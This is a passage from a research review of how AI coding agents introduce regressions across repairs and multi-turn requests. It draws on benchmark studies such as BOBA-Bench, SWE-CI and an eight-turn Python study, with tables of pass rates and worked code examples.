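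### Unnecessary edits and broken builds

Ho and colleagues studied the patches rather than how the agent works, and found a problem related to over-modification. They call it over-repair, in which a model changes or removes correct code when a small edit would have been enough. In their most successful setup, GPT-4o correctly repaired 39 of the 200 regressions. Two of the researchers then examined 59 unsuccessful repairs and classed seven of them (11.86%) as over-repair. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis, with 26 cases. GPT-4o is an old model and seven cases is a small number, so this is weak evidence of how common over-repair is today.

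In one of the seven, an extra check created the fault. A program that decodes messages from tracking devices needed to check that at least two bytes were left before it read a device's status. The model added six checks in four places. One of them skips the device's clock time if the message is too short to contain all of it. The program then reads the two or three leftover bytes as the status and records a wrong position. Every test passes because none uses a message cut off at that point.

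The seven cases do not include all the needless damage, because each failure received only one label. In another repair, the model should have corrected a calculation that runs only when a certain file exists, but it deleted the whole block. The tests passed because they never create that file, and Ho and colleagues classified the case under weak tests.

At the other extreme, some repairs cause obvious damage, such as code that no longer compiles. *TRELLIS* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied three mid-sized open-weight models on tasks in C, C++ and TypeScript. Depending on the model, 24% to 37% of attempts that ended with a patch introduced a compiler error along the way. Many of these errors are harmless intermediate steps, as when an agent is halfway through renaming a function. But 30% to 74% of the affected attempts still had an error in the final patch. The two ranges imply that somewhere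 between 7% and 27% of all final patches contained one. In 17% to 38% of the attempts that ended with an error, the agent had never compiled the affected file after introducing at least one of the errors.

The researchers' own system, Trellis, compiles code while the model is still writing it. When it detects an error, it returns to an earlier point and lets the model try again. For the smallest model, the share of edited files that compiled rose from 84.4% to 94.9%, and the share of tests passed rose from 61.2% to 68.0%. The share of tasks resolved did not improve significantly for any of the three models. Compiler errors are mainly a problem for weaker models. On PolyHunk, 98.8% of Codex's patches and all of Claude Code's compiled.

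### Damage that the official tests miss

Every rate so far depends on which tests the researchers ran, and SWE-bench runs only part of each project's test suite. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined how this affected results for patches from three repair systems. On average, 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong and passed only because of a flaw in SWE-bench's checks, according to a summary in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026).

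Running all the developers' tests would still leave some behaviour untested, so the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff. It focuses on the code a patch changed and writes tests that give different results for the agent's version and the human fix. It found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Two ordinary test generators, which try to run as much of the code as possible, found no differences. A difference suggests an error but doesn't prove one, because a bug report often leaves some behaviour open and the agent's choice may be as good as the developer's.

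*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method intended to produce tests that only wrong patches fail. The first stage adds tests for code that the human fix affects but the official tests never run. In the second stage, a model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to catch them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or 19.8%. Some of the rejected patches may be correct, because a new test can require a peculiarity of the human fix. Before the main experiment, the researchers checked all 500 tasks and found 53 with such a test. They corrected or removed those tests, but they may have missed others.

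In company code, patches can also pass the tests without matching the real fix. Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, let an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro make 20 attempts at each of 178 bugs. The agent produced at least one patch that passed the tests for 73% of the bugs reported by automatic tools, but at least one equivalent to the real fix for only 43%. For bugs reported by people, the figures were 25.6% and 17.9%.

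None of these percentages is a regression rate. A patch that passes the tests can still be wrong because it broke something or because it repaired only part of the fault. For example, an agent that corrected only one of Django's two username patterns would leave a fault behind without breaking anything.

At most 7% of Claude Code's patches on PolyHunk broke a test, but tests can miss regressions. If a fifth of the remaining 93% were also wrong, as the SWE-ABS result suggests, and all of those broke something, the true figure would be about 26%. It is probably much lower, because many wrong patches are merely incomplete, some of the rejected ones are fine, and PolyHunk ran each Java project's full test suite, which makes undetected damage less likely. Researchers could get a better estimate by also running tests like PatchDiff's on the unrepaired program. If the unrepaired program behaves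 like the human fix and the agent's patch does not, the agent has probably caused a regression. If the unrepaired program behaves like the agent's patch instead, the agent has more likely left part of the fault in place.

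## Forgotten requirements or conflicting ones

Counting regressions shows how often patches break working code, but not why the model wrote those patches. When a user makes several requests in a row, there are two obvious explanations. The model may forget an earlier request, either because the request is no longer in its input or because it is still there but has no effect on the answer. Or the model may account for the earlier request and still write new logic that contradicts the old. If forgetting is the cause, repeating the earlier requests should prevent most regressions. Repeating them should help much less if the logic conflicts, because the conflict often appears only when the code runs.

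### Eight requests for one function

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, compared the two explanations directly. They took 542 short Python exercises from two standard collections, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and turned each one into a conversation of eight turns. A turn is one request and the model's answer to it. The first request is the original exercise, and the other seven ask for changes, always in the same order and in almost the same words:

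1. Write the function.
2. Check the inputs and raise an error if they are invalid.
3. Also accept numbers that arrive as text, such as "7".
4. Add a cache, which stores results for reuse.
5. Add a new feature.
6. Turn the function into a class.
7. Add logging or usage statistics.
8. Make the main algorithm faster.

The later requests tell the model to preserve what it has already built. Each time, the model receives the whole conversation, including its own answers, so every earlier request stays in its input. After every turn, the researchers reran the original exercise's tests. From turn 6 they changed how the tests call the code, so that moving the function into a class did not count as a failure, but they kept the expected results the same. Six models worked through all the exercises, producing 26,016 answers. The table gives the average percentage of an exercise's tests that passed after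 each turn.

| Model | 1: write | 2: check inputs | 3: accept text | 4: cache | 5: extend | 6: class | 7: log | 8: speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.1 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5 | 75.4 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 59.3 | 63.8 | 66.5 | 59.7 | 57.9 |
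| DS-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5 | 71.3 | 24.7 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 56.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 47.8 | 47.8 | 47.4 | 47.7 | 31.6 |

Every model scored lower at the end than at the start. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of exercises passed fewer tests at the end than at the beginning. Even among the exercises that a model had solved completely at turn 1, between 45.9% and 81.7% failed at least one test at turn 8.

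The timing of the losses fits poorly with the forgetting explanation. If models gradually lost track of the original exercise, the damage should grow as the conversation gets longer. But GPT-4o lost 14.3 of its 17.8 points by turn 3, and only 0.3 points between turns 4 and 7, although its programs grew from 42 lines to 79. Qwen3-32B even regained 17 points between turns 3 and 6. Llama-3.1-8B fits the forgetting explanation better, since its largest loss came at the last turn. But that turn also involves rewriting the algorithm, which would be risky even for a model that forgot nothing.

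### Over-guarding and semantic collision

Ma and colleagues also sampled 384 failed answers across the models and turns, and four of the researchers independently labelled the main cause of each. All four agreed on 277. They attributed 55.7% of the 384 failures to conflict between turns and 21.1% to lost context. Another 10.7% came from the growth of the program, mostly because the model's output broke off or contained syntax errors. The remaining 12.5% were failures at the first turn, which cannot be regressions. Excluding those, conflict accounts for 64% and lost context for 24%.

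Nearly all the conflicts were of two types, which a small function can illustrate. It removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in their original order:

```
def unique(items):
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

Over-guarding (28.6% of all the labelled failures) means that a new check rejects inputs that the specification allows. Suppose the user asks for input validation, and the model adds two lines at the top:

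```
def unique(items):
    if not items:
        raise ValueError("items must not be empty")
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in result:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

An empty list has no duplicates, so `unique([])` should return an empty list, as it did before, but the check now makes it raise an error. A reviewer could easily approve the check because it looks careful. More than half of the over-guarding cases came at the two turns that asked for input checks and for support for numbers as text.

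Semantic collision (26.6%) means that new logic contradicts the old and produces a wrong result. Suppose the user now asks for a faster version:

```
def unique(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

A Python set removes duplicates quickly but does not preserve the order of the items, and sorting reorders them. `unique([3, 1, 3])` used to return `[3, 1]` and now returns `[1, 3]`. Half of the collisions came from requests for new features or better performance.

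The second example also shows how much the labels depend on judgement. An annotator could decide that the new algorithm conflicts with the old requirement, or that the model forgot that order mattered. The annotators saw the code, the requests and the failed tests, but they couldn't tell from these what influenced the model.

The tests also limit which answers can enter the sample, because they check only the original exercise. A model that dropped the input checks at turn 6 or the cache at turn 8 could still pass every test, and its answer would then never be a candidate for labelling. The study therefore probably underestimates forgetting of the later requests. The sample also favours faults that appear early. An excessive check that stays from turn 2 to turn 8 makes seven answers fail, and any of them could be sampled.

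Some of the requests may themselves conflict. The original `unique(["7", 7])` keeps both items, because one is text and the other is a number. If the third request makes the function convert "7" to 7, only one can remain. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their requests are unnatural for some exercises.

*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend web applications, largely rules out conflicting requirements. For 284 of its 288 follow-up requests, at least one application passed all five of the request's tests at once, and the researchers found no contradictory requirements in the other four. Yet 5.2% of previously passing tests no longer passed fully when rerun after a later request, so agents also break working behaviour when the requests are compatible.

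### Reminders compared with tests

Changing what the model receives gives better evidence of cause than a label does. Ma and colleagues reran all 542 conversations with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B under three further conditions: a recap, a gate, and both together. With the recap, each new request began with a one-line summary of earlier requests and a statement that they all still applied. With the gate, a program reran the exercise's tests after each turn. If the pass rate had fallen since the previous turn, the program rejected the answer, restored the last version that had passed, told the model how many tests had failed, and asked it to try again from that version. The model got one retry. If the retry passed fewer tests than the rejected answer, the program kept the rejected answer.

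| Model | Help | Tests passing at turn 1 | Tests passing at turn 8 | Points lost | Exercises with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 87.6% | 75.8% | 11.8 | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | recap | 91.2% | 80.1% | 11.1 | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | gate | 91.1% | 87.9% | 3.2 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | both | 90.5% | 87.0% | 3.5 | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 76.1% | 31.6% | 44.5 | 72.9% |
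| Llama-3.1-8B | recap | 76.1% | 35.8% | 40.3 | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | gate | 76.1% | 47.3% | 28.8 | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | both | 76.1% | 42.3% | 33.8 | 59.4% |

DeepSeek-V3's final scores overstate the recap's benefit. The unaided run was already about 3.6 points lower before any help began, because the model's answers to the same prompt can vary. Measured from each run's starting score, DeepSeek-V3 lost almost as much with the recap as without it. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose four runs all started at the same level, the recap prevented about 9% of the loss and the gate about 35%.

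The recap's small effect is only limited evidence against forgetting. In the paper's example, the recap before turn 4 summarizes turns 2 and 3 but leaves out the original exercise, which is the only thing the tests check. Its line about turn 2 also directly warns against over-guarding by telling the model not to reject inputs that used to be valid, so even the small gain may have come from preventing conflicts.

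The gate's strong effect does not settle the cause either, because a forgetful model would also benefit from seeing the last working version again on the retry. The gate uses the same tests as the final grading, so DeepSeek-V3's 87.9% is higher than one should expect when the grading tests are hidden. Still, on these exercises, checking the code worked much better than repeating the requests.

Adding the recap to the gate made the results slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3 and five points worse for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition was run only once, so these differences could be chance. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, shows that a small sample can mislead. When software repeated the latest finding to a coding agent based on a small Gemma 4 model, the agent solved 29 of the first 48 tasks, compared with 25 without the reminder. Over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without.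 When Renor repeated a task under the same conditions, the result differed in roughly a fifth of cases.

There are other reasons not to apply the percentages from the eight-turn study to today's coding agents. In 322 of the 542 exercises, the reference solution is at most three lines long. The order of requests never varied, so the effect of asking for validation is hard to separate from the effect of asking for it second. All six models are also well behind current ones and, unlike agents, could not run their code or search a project.

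### Evidence from newer agents

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 tasks in real projects. The agents could run code and kept the conversation from one request to the next. The researchers rechecked 642 requirements that had worked earlier and found that 73 (11.4%) had stopped working. All of GPT-6 Astra's rechecked requirements still worked.

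Feng and colleagues also found that agents completed 40.3% of tasks when they received the full specification at the start, and 51.6% when the same requirements arrived in stages. If forgetting earlier requirements were the main difficulty, staging should have lowered the completion rate. But staging also gave the agents several sessions instead of one, which may explain much of the gain.

In a third version, a simulated user also reported failures and asked for corrections. The researchers examined all 263 runs that still failed. The main cause was inconsistent handling of shared state between parts of the program in 14.8% of them, a missing user requirement in 4.9%, and earlier behaviour that the agent broke and did not restore in another 4.9%. Most of the rest failed because of more basic mistakes, such as code that did not compile or that the program never used. Agents can also learn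 from failure reports what they have left out, so they probably forget less in these runs than in ordinary use.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCode-Bench*, found another sign that clear instructions are not enough. In their tasks, an agent builds on its own code for 5 to 15 rounds and must keep meeting every requirement that still applies. Counting the best of four attempts, agents completed an average of 20.9% of the rounds when the follow-up requests were terse and 20.7% when the requests spelled out the required behaviour in detail. Only six tasks had the detailed requests, so this comparison is rough. When agents started from a correct version of the program, they could solve 57% of the rounds they had failed, so their own earlier code was often part of the problem.

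*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) reports results that point the other way. Its simulated user starts with a vague request and reveals its requirements gradually while inspecting the agent's work. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks with full instructions but only 26.7% in this setting, and GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%. When GPT 5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, about a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements.

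This contradicts the eight-turn study less than it appears to. Raghavendra and colleagues count a requirement as forgotten if the agent ignored it and never implemented it. Regressions have a separate label, and the other labels' shares leave only about 7% for it. Forgetting may well explain why an agent leaves work undone without explaining why it breaks finished work.

Results from tools that help an agent remember fit this distinction. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same project, found that carrying over the history of earlier fixes helped only marginally. In *StateHarness*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 37 of these series to test a system that keeps structured notes for Claude Sonnet 5 on what it has learned, what it has changed and what it still has to do. The share of bugs fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, but pass-to-pass regressions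 also rose, from 16 to 23. The counts are small, and an agent that repairs more has more chances to break something. In separate tests on restructuring code, the notes made the agent more likely to update imports and documentation after a change, chores that an agent might forget.

Memory matters more when an agent switches between several tasks. In *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), seven agents switched between five unfinished tasks in one conversation. Each task had its own copy of the project, so the code for one could not conflict with the code for another. The share of tasks solved was still 11.5 percentage points lower on average than when the agents worked on the same tasks without interruption.

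With an add-on that selected the relevant history and kept notes on each task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 47.0% of the interrupted tasks instead of 31.5%, about the same as the 46.5% it solved without interruptions. Selecting the relevant history accounted for 11 points of the 15.5-point gain. The agent's main problem seems to have been too much text about other tasks, rather than too little information about the current one.

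In long sessions, requests can also disappear altogether. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces it with a summary, which the model usually writes. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined these summaries in a programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. The eight-turn study could not detect this kind of forgetting, because its models always received the full conversation.

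A written record of the requirements seems to help some agents more than others. *When the Specification Emerges* (2026) compared agents that received a specification gradually with agents that received it all at once. Gradual delivery made Claude Code's work considerably less faithful to the specification, and an external record of the requirements recovered 90% of the difference. Codex's work lost little faithfulness, so there was little for a record to recover.

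Salle and colleagues found that, in real sessions between users and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often reconstruct a forgotten feature from the code, but it cannot recover an instruction like "don't touch the alarm threshold" that way if the user gave it only in the conversation.

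## Regressions over long sequences of changes

An agent that forgets nothing can still do damage over a long job, because it makes many changes and each one carries some risk. Let *h* be the chance that a single request goes wrong. If that chance is the same every time, and one mistake does not make another more likely, the chance of completing *n* requests without a mistake is

$$P(\text{clean}) = (1-h)^n$$

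An agent that gets 95% of requests right has *h* = 0.05. Its chance of getting all 20 requests in a sequence right is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so almost two thirds of such sequences contain at least one mistake.

| Failure rate per request | 5 requests | 20 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% clean | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

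To keep nine out of ten 20-request sequences clean, an agent could afford a mistake in only about one request in 190.

The formula gives the chance that nothing ever goes wrong, not the chance that the program works at the end. An agent may repair an earlier mistake, or it may build on the mistake, which can make later requests fail as well.

### Twenty rounds of maintenance

The first large measurement came in early 2026 from SWE-CI, the benchmark in which one agent writes requirements and a second writes code to meet them. Chen and colleagues built its 100 tasks from 68 Python projects. In each task, the agents start with an old version of a project and try to bring it up to a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. Twenty models from eight companies attempted the tasks.

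The researchers calculated a zero-regression rate, the share of tasks in which no round broke a passing test. Most models scored below 0.25, and only two Claude Opus models scored above 0.5. If every task took the full 20 rounds, a score of 0.25 would mean that about 7% of rounds caused a regression. But stronger models finished early, while weaker ones tended to use all 20 rounds. Some of the stronger models' lead therefore comes from having fewer chances to break something.

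SWE-CI's rules also make regressions more likely than in ordinary work. The prompts forbid both agents from running tests, so the programming agent can't discover during its round that it has broken something. The other agent then sees the broken test in its list of failures and can ask for a repair, but the task no longer counts as free of regressions.

In later rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, and each regression affected a smaller share of the tests for 11 of the 20. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents complete the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, making more but smaller edits. That is plausible, but the evidence for a general trend is weak, because if increases and decreases were equally likely, 12 or more of the 20 models would show an increase about a quarter of the time.

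### Twenty requests without feedback

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested newer agents that could run tests but received no feedback on their finished work. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests each, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. A language model wrote each request from the tests the developers had added, without seeing the developers' code.

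The agent receives each request in a new conversation and starts from the code as it stood after the previous request. It isn't told that the requests form a chain or whether its work was correct. After each request, hidden tests check both the new behaviour and the behaviour that earlier requests established, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass. Ten models each made eight attempts at every chain.

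| Model | Requests completed inside chains | Chains completed | Chains completed with no miss or regression | Attempts with a regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
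| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

A chain is complete if the program passes every hidden test after the last request. On average, the agents completed 51.4% of chains, and they completed 39.6% of all chains without a miss or regression. The second figure is close to the 36% that the formula gives for a 5% failure rate.

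Cuadron and Gupta also checked the formula for each model. In chains that were still clean, 3% to 6% of requests caused the first failure, depending on the model. Applying each model's rate 20 times overestimates the share of chains still clean after 20 requests by only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The close fit shows that the rate was fairly steady, but it does not test the formula independently, because the rate comes from the same chains.

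Every model's rate was at least as high in the last five requests as in the first five, and GPT-6 Astra's doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. This is slightly surprising because the hardest chains fail early, so the ones still clean near the end should be easier than average. The rate may not fall because the agent has more earlier behaviour to preserve with each request.

#### Why 95% becomes 66 to 84%

Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 66% to 84% of requests in chains. Most of this gap comes from how completed requests are counted. In a chain, a request counts as complete only if the tests that earlier requests left failing now pass too. An agent that makes a mistake at request 3 of 20 and never repairs it therefore fails the remaining 17 requests as well, even if it does all the new work correctly.

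Across all ten models, agents caused a new failure at 8.6% of requests. At another 18.3%, the new work was fine and only old failures remained. If only new failures count, the success rate inside chains is about 91%.

The single-request figures may also slightly overstate the models' ability. The ten models completed between 93% and 97% of single requests when they started from the developers' own code. But that comparison includes only points in a project that the agent could also reach by itself, using retries if needed, with every earlier request passing. Depending on the model, 40 to 64 of the 140 projects had no such point.

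### What agents break, and why they miss it

Of the chains' first failures, 55.6% were silent misses, in which only tests for the new request failed. In another 38.5%, the new request's tests all passed but the agent broke earlier behaviour, so a benchmark that ran only the new tests would have accepted those patches. In the remaining 5.9%, tests for both the new request and earlier behaviour failed.

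Most regressions damaged the agent's own work. Of the 731 first failures that included a regression, 85% broke a test from an earlier request in the same chain, typically one about three requests back. In one example, from Cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs, request 8 was to add three markers that a programmer can place above a function. Either of two of them, used alone, had to turn the function into a command. GPT-5.6 built this correctly. Request 9 was to make all three markers work together on one function.

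In its new conversation, GPT-5.6 searched the project's history for behaviour to preserve. It found that the markers had been added in the latest change and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve" (a decorator is Python's name for such a marker). It rewrote two of the markers so that they did nothing without the third. The new test passed, but two tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain. The two requests were compatible, since five other models satisfied both on their first attempt.

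Claude Fable 5 made a different kind of mistake in a library that reads and writes LookML, a language for describing data. An earlier request had removed a colon from the output format, but two of the project's visible tests still expected it. While working on an unrelated request, Fable 5 saw those tests fail and put the colon back "so all tests pass". The visible tests were out of date, so restoring the colon broke two hidden tests. Fable 5 removed the colon again three requests later.

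Both mistakes were easier to make because BOBA-Bench never adds its hidden tests to the project. Developers usually store tests with the code they check, so later programmers can run them. When Cuadron and Gupta made the tests for earlier requests visible, the share of next requests that GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 completed rose by 4 to 5 percentage points. Regression rates in well-tested projects are probably lower than those in the table.

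The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but this did little to prevent misses. The hidden tests rejected 8.3% of submissions that followed a passing run, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. An agent that misunderstands a request can write the same misunderstanding into its tests. In at least 43 of a separate sample of 300 silent misses, the agent had seen a warning in its own test output, which named a test that later failed in the hidden check. That test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it.

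A language model labelled the 4,787 failed requests, and a second model reran the doubtful ones. The labels attribute 795 failures (17%) to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or contradicted it, rather than to the agent. However, another model or another attempt had passed 4,614 of the 4,787 requests, so very few were impossible.

The projects are also small, with a median of about 420 lines of code at the start of their first chain, and all are in Python. Failure rates may differ in large systems.

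### What happens after a mistake

Agents seldom repaired what they had broken or missed. Depending on the model, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain later passed, usually within a request or two. Of 1,697 chains in which something went wrong, 360 passed every test at the end. These repaired chains explain why agents completed 51.4% of chains but kept only 39.6% clean throughout.

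An unrepaired mistake also seems to make the next request harder. In the chains, agents caused a new failure at 6.6% of requests when all earlier tests passed and at 15.8% when some already failed. That comparison is unfair, because chains with old failures tend to be the difficult ones. Cuadron and Gupta therefore took requests that followed a silent miss and had three models attempt the same requests on the developers' code:

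| Model | Next request fails after the agent's own miss | Same request fails on the developers' code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% | 8.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% | 15.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% | 19.4 |

The figures count only failures of the new request's own tests, so the earlier failure is not counted twice. For Fable 5, the difference is small enough to be chance. For the other two, the broken code clearly led to more failures. The conditions did not match exactly, since the agents in the first column continued an existing conversation and those in the second started a new one.

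### A single message that something is wrong

One agent could stop the damage early by reviewing another's work if it could recognize the mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations to review, half of them wrong, and let it run tests. The reviewers were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models, the two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. The agents that wrote the wrong implementations had all failed to catch the faults, so these faults were harder to detect than average.

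The researchers then resent any of the first 19 requests that left any of the chain's hidden tests failing. They told the agent that verification had failed, but not what was wrong, and gave it one round to repair the code. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points for individual models. The share of newly failing tests that passed after the next request rose from 8–30% to 28–60%.

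The same message increased the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points, though the increase was statistically clear for only four of the ten models. An extra repair round is another edit that could break something. The agent also starts the round in a new conversation, so it has to work out again how its own code fits together before it can change it safely.

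Completion and regressions can rise together. For example, an agent might repair a missed requirement from request 5, break something from request 2, and fix that at request 8. The chain is complete at the end, but it still counts as having a regression. The trade is good if only the final version matters, but less attractive if people use the program between requests, because they will run into more temporary breakage. The message also takes time, adding between 47 and 294 model calls to a typical chain.

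Another experiment isolated the risk of the repair round itself. On 100 chains, the researchers sometimes told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that verification had failed when the work was correct. GPT-5.6 broke its correct work in 1.4% of these rounds and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7%. This risk also compounds over a chain. When half of all correct submissions triggered a false alarm, the seven or eight false alarms per chain ruined 10 of GPT-5.6's chains and 12 of GPT-6 Astra's.

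Giving an agent more information helps more than repeating the same message. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of silent misses after one round with the bare message, and about 46% after one round that also named the failing tests. With the bare message alone, they needed about three rounds to repair as many. After eight rounds, more than 40% of the misses remained.

These results assume a verifier that always recognizes failed work, which the hidden tests could do and a reviewing agent could not. A real project would need to choose which checks to install instead.

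### Is agent-written code a worse base?

Agents might do worse on later requests because their earlier code works but is harder to build on than a human's, or because it already contains failures. In the first case they need to write code that is easier to extend, and in the second they need to find and repair their mistakes sooner.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found evidence for the first explanation. Their method, CodeThread, takes an ordinary benchmark task, empties the functions involved, and has an agent rewrite them. The researchers keep the rewritten functions only if they pass the existing tests and do not already solve the task. The same model then attempts the task twice, once with the developers' functions and once with the rewritten ones.

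In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the model solved fewer tasks on the agent's code than on the developers' code. The largest gap was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Each task ran only once per condition, so many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, and one benchmark had only 16 tasks. But in the 454 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on the developers' code 64% of the time, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. All four models tested (GLM 4.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and MiniMax M2.5) are well behind current ones.

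Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a different conclusion. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Five coding systems with two models each produced 1,996 such pairs. The researchers then sorted the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed the tests for all earlier tasks. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, that starting from the agent's own changes made:

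| Agent's starting code | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |

Agents scored 5.6 points lower on average when they built on their own changes, and the drop was concentrated in cases where their earlier work had already failed. Neither number in the last row is clearly different from zero.

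Part of the −21.9 follows by definition, because an agent that inherits a failing test has to repair it to succeed. The −7.6 does not, because it counts only the new task. An old failure can spread to later tasks. In a library that reads patch files, an agent had to add a function that accepts a patch as text. It lost the line endings when it split the text into lines, which made the hidden tests fail. The next task asked for similar behaviour elsewhere in the library. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed again.

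The last row doesn't rule out some harm from the code itself. For the new task alone, the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.0 to +1.1 points, so a loss of up to four points remains possible, as large as many of the gaps Patel and colleagues found. The pairs in that row are also easier. Starting from the developers' code, agents fully solved 54.3% of them, compared with 23.7% of the pairs where their own earlier work had failed. Agent code may be a worse starting point on difficult tasks, where agents rarely produce a version that passes.

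To separate the two explanations, researchers need to give the same agent the same task from three starting points: the developers' code, agent code that passes all earlier tests, and agent code that does not. CodeThread lacks the third. SWE-Maintain has all three, but whether an agent starts from the second or the third depends on which of its earlier changes happened to pass. Cuadron and Gupta deliberately created the second by letting each agent retry every earlier request until it passed. Across eleven models, agents then did about 1 point worse on their own code than on the developers'. The loss was statistically clear for three models, at roughly 3 to 4 points. An undetected miss had a larger effect, raising the failure rate of the next request by 9 to 19 points. Inherited failures are therefore the larger problem for recent agents, although some models also seem to write code that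 is slightly harder to extend.

Style is a poor guide to which code will cause later failures. Chen and colleagues found that successful solutions from all 20 models scored worse than the developers' solutions on a maintainability index, which is based partly on code complexity. But in the studies by Patel and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, some tasks failed because an agent had written the earlier code, and the complexity of that code did not predict these failures.

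Patel and colleagues found one warning sign in the agents' code, a change in how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. For example, the developers' function raises an error where the agent's silently returns nothing. When the two attempts at a task had different outcomes, such a change multiplied the odds that the failure was on the agent's code by 1.83. A language model traced the failing test to the change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

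These changes make the two explanations harder to separate. A function that handles errors differently from the original may contain a fault that the existing tests don't cover, and the next task then inherits that fault. Something similar happened with a scheduling library in SWE-Maintain. The agent had to make it work with Python 3, which removed the `xrange` function. The developers defined the old name once for the whole file, but the agent replaced it only in the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. By the third task, the file contained newer code that relied on the developers' definition, and 8 of the 10 tests failed on the agent's version.

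## Repairs that undo each other

A repair process oscillates when it returns to an earlier state of the code and repeats the same changes. An agent that tries an edit, finds that more tests fail and restores the old version is following good practice, and it oscillates only if it then makes the same edit again. Claude Fable 5 removed, restored and again removed a colon in the LookML library, and it would have been oscillating if it had continued this way.

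### Fixed points, cycles and transients

One round of repair can be treated as a function *f* that takes the current code and returns the next version:

$$C_{n+1} = f(C_n)$$

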